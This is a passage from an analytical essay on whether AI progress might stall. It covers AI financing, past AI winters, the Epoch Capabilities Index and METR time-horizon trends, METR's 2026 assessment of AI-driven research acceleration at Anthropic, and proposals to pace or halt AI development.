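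Lenders were willing to back Anthropic even when it was much smaller. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google-designed chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the systems, covers most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that amount. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

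This is good evidence about a boom, when lenders expect AI revenue to grow. In a downturn, the same guarantees could spread the damage, because Broadcom would owe lenders up to $29 billion just as its own sales were falling. An account of a panel in The Information disagrees with Epoch AI and calls capital the main bottleneck, putting the cost of meeting demand for data centres by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion. The panellists came from companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out, so they feel any shortage of capital early. Both views could be right if capital is the main bottleneck in some years but not in others.

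### What the AI winters cut and what survived

Investors and governments have lost faith in AI before. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain then limited its support to a few universities. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, came under pressure to fund work with clear military uses, and it cut its support for more open-ended AI research. Large-scale funding returned in the early 1980s, when companies became interested in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists.

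Research continued on a smaller scale. Stanford researchers developed MYCIN, an early expert system that recommended treatments for serious infections. In his 1974 doctoral thesis, Paul Werbos described a method for training neural networks, later known as backpropagation, that developers still use for nearly all large AI models.

Another AI winter began in the late 1980s. Expert systems were expensive to maintain, and the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987 as ordinary machines became cheaper and just as capable. DARPA cut its AI spending again, and Japan ended its Fifth Generation computer project in 1992 without achieving its main aims. Many researchers avoided the term "AI" well into the 1990s. But in 1989 a team at Bell Labs led by Yann LeCun trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.

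Each AI winter lasted between six and ten years, depending on which funders one counts. AI research continued through both, and chips kept improving because people bought computers for other reasons. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip rose about 30-fold in a decade, so researchers who returned to neural networks had far better hardware than those who had given up on them.

A new AI winter might slow chip progress. AI companies now buy almost all of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so if they stopped buying, manufacturers would have much less reason to improve them. Vinge imagined chip progress failing in this way, for lack of customers. On the other hand, most AI researchers in the 1970s depended on a few government agencies, so one sceptical report could do a lot of damage. Such a report would do much less damage to today's industry, which earns almost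 $200 billion a year from customers.

### What a fall in investment would do now

If investment fell, the world would still have the chips it had already bought and would keep adding new ones. The table estimates the effect, starting from Epoch AI's figure of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them that year. The estimates assume that sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, that chips improve by 30% a year after that, and that none wear out.

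| Investment in AI chips from 2027 | World AI compute at the end of 2029, compared with the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rises enough for sales of compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 16 times as much |
| Stays at its 2026 level | 4.2 times |
| Falls by half and stays there | 2.6 times |
| Falls by 90% and stays there | 1.3 times |

If investment fell by half, compute would still grow by almost 40% a year, but AI would improve much more slowly. In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. In their model, if research compute rose 2.6-fold over three years, time horizons would therefore become about 2.6 times as long, compared with about 35 times on the old trend of doubling every seven months. The scenario in the last row is closer to a pause, and probably only a war over Taiwan or a complete loss of confidence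 would cause it.

Companies couldn't cut all their spending immediately, because they commit to some purchases in advance. By the end of September 2026, Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to Fitzgerald. A fall in share prices in 2027 might therefore not slow the growth of compute much until 2028 or later.

Revenue from existing models would also limit how far spending could fall. You and Bye think that if progress stopped in August 2027, after another year of fast growth, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry, because many people and firms would not have finished adopting it. Some of that revenue would pay for chips and research, but companies that didn't expect better models might prefer to return the money to shareholders.

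A single company's failure would do less harm than a general loss of confidence. OpenAI, for example, owns very little of the hardware it uses. If it went bankrupt, its cloud providers would still have the chips and could rent them to someone else, probably at a lower price. Hardware has already passed from one AI company to another without a bankruptcy. Elon Musk's xAI built a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents for its own models, and in 2026 it rented the whole site to Anthropic.

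## Whether AI progress is slowing or speeding up now

Investors are paying for chips because they expect AI models to keep improving. If models had already stopped improving, investors could stop paying, and progress could stall without any shortage, war or ban. Twice in recent years, many observers thought progress was stalling.

### The walls of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. In August 2025, GPT-5 disappointed many users, and commentators again said that AI progress had stalled.

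The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, can be used to check these claims. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training gained 6 points a year, so the older approach had not plateaued, but the new one soon overtook it. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It scored almost 9 points more than GPT-4o, released the previous May, but 5 points less than o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier.

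By this measure, progress did not slow with GPT-5. It scored 2.5 points more than the previous best model, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and a rate of 14 points a year implies a gain of about 2.2 points in that time. Users who expected a leap as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had already received most of that improvement in smaller steps from earlier models.

| Model | Release | Score on the index |
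|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Scores did flatten earlier, though that period attracted less attention. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, and the model that took it scored only 0.3 points higher. Someone looking at these scores in early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that progress had plateaued, but the fastest ten months in the table came immediately afterward.

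### How Epoch AI combines the benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years. At first every model fails it, and later every good model scores near 100%, so it can no longer show which is better. The index gets around this by linking old benchmarks to new ones. Epoch AI draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. The underlying formula is

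expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, choosing the ones that best fit the actual results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If s is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 10 points below should score 12%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both of their tests.

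The formula doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A single score hides differences between skills. For example, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Claude models are better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores suggest.

The scores are not precise enough to reveal a short stall. The 90% confidence interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the recent rate. Claude Opus 5, released six weeks later, scored about a point lower, but that is almost no evidence about whether progress had stopped.

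The trend is clearer over longer periods. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of it in three, mostly because of reasoning models. Since those models arrived, the best public score has risen by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5. Progress therefore sped up in 2024, and by this measure its pace barely changed over the next 21 months.

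### Time horizons beyond the range of the tests

METR's time horizons use human working time as the unit, which is easier to interpret than points on an index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates the time for tasks without reliable human results.
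2. Each AI attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and k is 1, the AI should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

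*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

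Before METR updated its tasks that month, they had become too easy to measure the best models reliably. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. When an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the estimate of its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on a handful of failures. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

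Cotra's forecasts show how hard the pace has been to predict. In January 2026, she expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she thought this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. By November, the best measured models had reached about a working week, or 40 hours, which was above her first forecast but below her second.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and for people who failed them. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 40 hours could really be 17 or 92, but if the error affects every model equally, it does not change the growth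 rate. The reanalysis could not test for an error that grows with task length, which might occur if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

Equal multiples of human time are not always equally hard for AI either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming equal difficulty. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had passed that easier range by the end of 2024, and horizons have grown faster since then. Correcting for difficulty would therefore make the recent acceleration look larger.

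### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Public models can be a poor guide to what AI companies are doing now, because the companies use new models internally before releasing them. In 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

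According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for the work for free.

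METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

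When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

A rough check using Epoch AI's public scores suggests that Claude models have been improving faster. The best Claude score rose by about 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by 22.4 points a year up to Fable 5, which is 1.7 times as fast. The ratio is only 1.4 if the comparison ends six weeks later, with Opus 5.

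| Comparison | Recent pace divided by earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise METR) |
| Anthropic's version of the index, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Public Claude models on Epoch AI's index | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Best public model from any developer on Epoch AI's index, before and after GPT-5 | 1.0 |

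Some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up, since its best model was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and slightly ahead of OpenAI's best by June 2026. Catching up can't explain all of the acceleration, because the estimate of 1.4 includes the other developers and Anthropic's unreleased models have surpassed the public ones.

A single jump could also look like acceleration. Anthropic released a new, larger class of model called Mythos in 2026, and a company can't repeat the gain from a larger model every few months. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a jump followed by progress at the old rate, but says the unreleased ones rule this out. The forum user dprkay (2026) found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. On that reading, the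 lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's headline figure.

METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outsiders can't check how it reached them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

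Anthropic might have wanted to look fast because it was about to sell shares to the public, but its earlier public statements were more cautious. In an August report, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

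METR also looked for anything that might slow progress in the next 12 months. Globaia reports that METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data, and thought there was a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it said it might be missing some. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion too, but the conclusion is consistent with Epoch AI's about chips, power and data up to 2030.

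### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

This surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher" to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is narrower than AGI, but a company that reached it would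 no longer need to hire people to keep expanding its research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but experiments use compute as well. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Greenblatt:

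software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stays the same, doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much research labour. If compute also doubles, labour only has to double, and it accounts for 55% of the speed-up. Tadepalli's own calculation puts AI's share below half.

If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration depends heavily on continued investment. In the example where labour and compute both double, doubling labour alone would have raised the pace by only 46%. A chip shortage would then slow progress just as AI was becoming most useful for research, much as in Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown.

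The formula is also relevant to whether AI that improves AI would set off runaway progress. Under it, ten times as much research labour on the same chips gives about 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times as much gives about 12.6 times. Returns diminish but have no ceiling, so enough AI labour could still speed up progress enormously. If experiments are the limit instead, as Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes, extra labour would add almost nothing. Anthropic's data can't yet show which is right, because its AI labour and compute have been growing together.

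In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, and a year of data is too short to show which effect is stronger.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

Nearly all the figures above come from tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Such tasks also best suit reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful attempts. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where the result may take a year to arrive and experts may still disagree about it. If training on checkable tasks teaches models little about other work, AI could keep setting records on those tasks without ever reaching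 AGI.

METR's newest tests support this worry. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. OpenAI also reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which were easier to check.

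Earlier work had suggested the same. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that it is hard to maintain. In July 2026, Epoch AI introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, and the results suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience. Hassabis had listed continual learning among the breakthroughs that AGI would probably need. Running a shop also depends on it, and the best models struggled to do that too that summer.

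The best reply is that these results mostly show how far behind AI is on open-ended work, while whether it stalls depends on how fast it is improving, which a single test can't measure. Suppose AI's time horizon on open-ended work is only a fiftieth of its 40-hour horizon on software, or 48 minutes. If the shorter horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 40 hours in about 20 months. If it doubles once a year, it takes more than five and a half years, and if it isn't growing, it never reaches 40 hours.

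There is some evidence of improvement. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, although time horizons differ widely between fields. On the test-design task, METR rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That is a large change for one year, although it is in some tension with the finding that none of the designs was useful. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

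The mathematical proofs of 2026 are only a partial counterexample. They suggest that training on checkable tasks can produce originality, but proofs are themselves checkable. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found, mainly in programming and mathematics, may not extend to work that is harder to check. Revenue is a useful test because customers pay for whatever work they find valuable. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that leading AI companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and that in early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. But much of this revenue comes from programmers, so its growth doesn't show that AI has mastered other jobs.

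### Why the present pace could still fade

Even on checkable tasks, some of the recent speed may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because developers had been spending a rapidly growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning. That share can't exceed 100%. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 5% of a developer's training compute, and each year its compute grows tenfold while total training compute triples. Its share rises to 17% after one year and 56% after two. Another tenfold increase in the third year would require more than the total, so growth in reinforcement learning compute must slow even if total compute keeps tripling.

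As of November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year. The argument could still prove right in 2027, unless developers find a new source of progress, as they did with reasoning models in 2024, or AI makes research efficient enough to compensate.

Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that all measures of AI ability, unlike thermometers, lack units of constant size. If he is right, a rise from 150 to 160 on the index may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 140 to 150, so a chart can't firmly establish that AI progress is accelerating or stalling. The same problem affects METR's estimate for Anthropic, since "twice as fast" assumes that a point gained in 2026 is as large an improvement as a point gained in 2024.

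### What a stall would look like

Lewis's objection is weaker against claims of a plateau than against claims of a slowdown. To detect a plateau, people only need to know which of two models is better, not by how much. If developers kept training new models that could not beat the old ones on tests with plenty of room for improvement, progress would have stopped whatever units were used.

If the best public model's score on Epoch AI's index keeps rising by 14 points a year, it should reach about 176 in June 2027. A score still near 163 would mean that the record had hardly moved for a year. That would be a serious warning of a stall, though progress resumed after GPT-4's long run at the top. If the length of the tasks that models can complete, as METR measures it, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then by the middle of 2027 the best models should succeed about half the time at tasks that take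 a person a working month. If the doubling time went back to seven months, they would reach that point in early 2028, which would suggest a slowdown but hardly a stall.

Public scores could also flatten for reasons unrelated to research, such as companies keeping their best models private or tests becoming too easy again. Internal data like Anthropic's would help identify the cause, which is one reason the redactions matter.

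As of December 2026, AI progress shows no visible sign of stalling on work that can be checked. The closest thing to a warning is OpenAI's flat revenue after the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, but Anthropic was growing quickly at the same time. A stall on open-ended work would be much easier to miss. If METR's researchers still find AI-designed tests useless in late 2027, after time horizons have grown another tenfold, progress will have stalled on the kind of judgement that AI needs to direct its own research.

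## Whether governments and companies could halt progress on purpose

Even if AI research never stalls by itself, people could decide to stop it. Chalmers thought this was the most likely kind of defeater. By December 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were asking governments to slow the industry down. Slowing research would delay AGI, but preventing it permanently would require a halt that bound every country able to build it and outlasted the governments that agreed to it.

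### What a lasting halt would need

A halt in one country could delay AGI by years, but others would still build it. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Suppose only the United States stopped, when its laboratories were three years of work from AGI and Chinese ones were nine months behind. If the Chinese laboratories worked just as fast, they would reach AGI in three years and nine months. They have fewer chips and learn a lot from American models, so they might slow down too. At half the pace, they would need seven and a half years.

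A halt that covered every capable country would need enforcement. Enforcement is easier for AI than for most technologies, because the most advanced chips depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Someone who hid half a percent of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 would have as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2023, several months after it released GPT-4.

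Cheating would also get cheaper every year. Suppose that training AGI would cost $100 billion when the halt began. If chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective each year, the price would fall to about $7 billion after ten years. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued as well, the price would fall to about $50 million after five years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow if the halt restricted experiments too. To last, a halt would have to cover not only large training runs but also research into methods and, eventually, the improvement of chips that people want for other purposes.

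The hardest condition to meet is making a halt last. For a halt to have an even chance of lasting a century, the risk of a breakdown has to stay below 0.7% a year. If ten countries each have a 1% chance per year of leaving an agreement, and one departure would end it, the agreement has a 5% chance of lasting 30 years. Some supporters of permanent restraint have given up on the idea for practical reasons. H.F., who had argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for accepting a world without AGI, wrote in January 2024 that permanently stalling technology was no longer a realistic option.

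### Nuclear power, human cloning and Japanese guns

Hanson, who opposes a pause, writes that people with the power to hold back a big change have typically just blocked it indefinitely. When a reader of his blog asked for examples, someone, apparently Hanson, replied that nuclear energy is the classic one. Another comment listed 274 operating reactors in just five countries, including 94 in the United States and 63 in China. The reply was that nuclear energy's potential had been vastly larger.

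Nuclear power slowed down worldwide and stopped in a few countries, while construction shifted to others. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors after the 1970s, and nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China has been building more than any other country. Public opposition only partly caused the slowdown, since reactors were also expensive compared with coal and gas.

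Human cloning comes closer to a complete stop. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned child in the 30 years since. Dozens of countries ban human cloning. But related research continued. Scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos in 2013 to obtain stem cells, and a Chinese team later cloned monkeys.

The ban on cloning children has been easy to keep because few people want to break it. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and a cloned child would give a company or an army no advantage over its rivals. But AGI would give enormous advantages to whoever built it. Even a widely shared norm may not restrain everyone, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui showed in 2018 when he announced the birth of gene-edited twins.

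The longest of these halts was in Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in large numbers. In the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa shoguns took control of the whole country, put gunmakers under licence and ordered few new weapons. Farmers went on using guns against wild animals, so Japan didn't give guns up, as popular accounts sometimes claim it did. But gun design changed little there for about two centuries, while development continued in Europe and America.

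The shoguns could do this because they had no serious rival at home and faced little threat from abroad. American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan was soon buying and making modern weapons. This fits Hanson's observation that when people have blocked a big change, outside forces have later unblocked it. One of his readers objected that a global pause on AI would have no outsiders. That's true, and a global pause might last longer as a result. But no single authority rules the world and could impose one, so governments would have to agree to it while they were still competing.

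### What AI companies and politicians proposed in 2026

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Dean Ball, who signed it, said that most signers he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). With a slowdown of that kind, progress would still accelerate, but less than it otherwise would.

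The employees appealed to the government because the laboratories face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Every laboratory might prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by carrying on whatever its rivals do, so without a binding agreement they all carry on.

According to Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), on 12 September, after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, replied that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). He told reporters that safety was up to the developers and that "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

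Sacks is right that a company can slow down by itself, and two did so that autumn. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This had little effect on the pace of research, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 by the end of November. Anthropic went further by postponing pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any record-setting model before using it to develop better ones.

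Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of competitive pressure. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that he defends the postponement as "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, a six-week delay now sets the company back as much as a twelve-week delay used to. It slows worldwide progress much less, because Anthropic's rivals are still working.

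The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that getting from the start of self-improvement to extreme capabilities takes six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

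Amodei wants Congress to require such waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and rules that hold back models whose safety lags behind their abilities. Testers could block training as well as releases. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

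Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill would apparently ban AGI as well as superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would probably include Legg's minimal AGI.

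The bill is not law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. In September, Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, called consensus on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year". Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, according to Parekh, which makes some regulation more likely. But Trump has resisted stricter oversight, and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

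The US government has shown that it can act quickly. In the summer, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. These measures restricted access to finished models, but halting research would require inspectors to see what companies were doing before they had a product.

### What a limit on research compute would do

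In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, proposes that companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make AI more capable, starting in January 2027. The limit covers experiments, training, data generation and the AI agents that help with this work. Companies would use the rest to serve customers and do safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year.

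In their illustration, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, so a 15% limit cuts that compute by a factor of about 4.3. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By the same rule, a 4.3-fold cut slows it by a factor of about 2.8. Research that would have taken six months would then take nearly 17, a delay of about 11 months. This is only a rough check on their figure, and a company that now uses a smaller share of its compute for capabilities research would slow down less.

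The limit would also weaken over time. If a company's total compute tripled every year, the 15% allowed for research would match its original research compute (64% of the old total) after about 16 months. Research would still be slower than without the limit.

The estimate assumes that companies respect the limit from the start. To check compliance, every company would log what its chips were doing, sort the work into categories, and let an independent auditor verify the totals. Larsen and Dean admit that in many cases it is unclear whether research counts as capabilities research, and they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan. The plan starts in January, and no law or agreement requires companies to follow it.

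Companies would give up less revenue under this proposal than under any of the others, though. Anthropic's customers were running into usage limits in April, so chips moved from research to serving customers could earn money immediately. Audits would also help with the prisoner's dilemma, because each company could see whether its rivals were keeping to the limit on research chips.

Governments could regulate something other than compute. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a cap on capability, measured by something like the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also suggests making companies wait perhaps nine months after training a model before using it for AI research. Both rules would require outsiders to examine unreleased models.

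### What happens when a halt ends

A temporary halt can make progress faster afterwards, because people can keep making and buying chips while they're barred from using them for AI research. In an essay, Forethought criticises a proposed US–China deal that would pause software progress from about 2030 while compute kept growing. Forethought expects roughly 100 times as much compute by 2033 and another 100-fold increase by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, an intelligence explosion would happen about 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. If the deal broke down in 2040, it would happen about 600 times as fast and take less than a day.

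Such a deal would still delay AGI by almost as long as it lasted. If AGI was one year away in 2030, a ten-year pause would postpone it from 2031 to 2040. Researchers would probably catch up more slowly than the numbers imply. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a huge training run goes better if developers did a smaller one a year earlier, so they would need time after a pause to regain practice. It also warns that companies might evade a limit on training, or a court might suddenly strike it down.

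### Delaying AGI and preventing it

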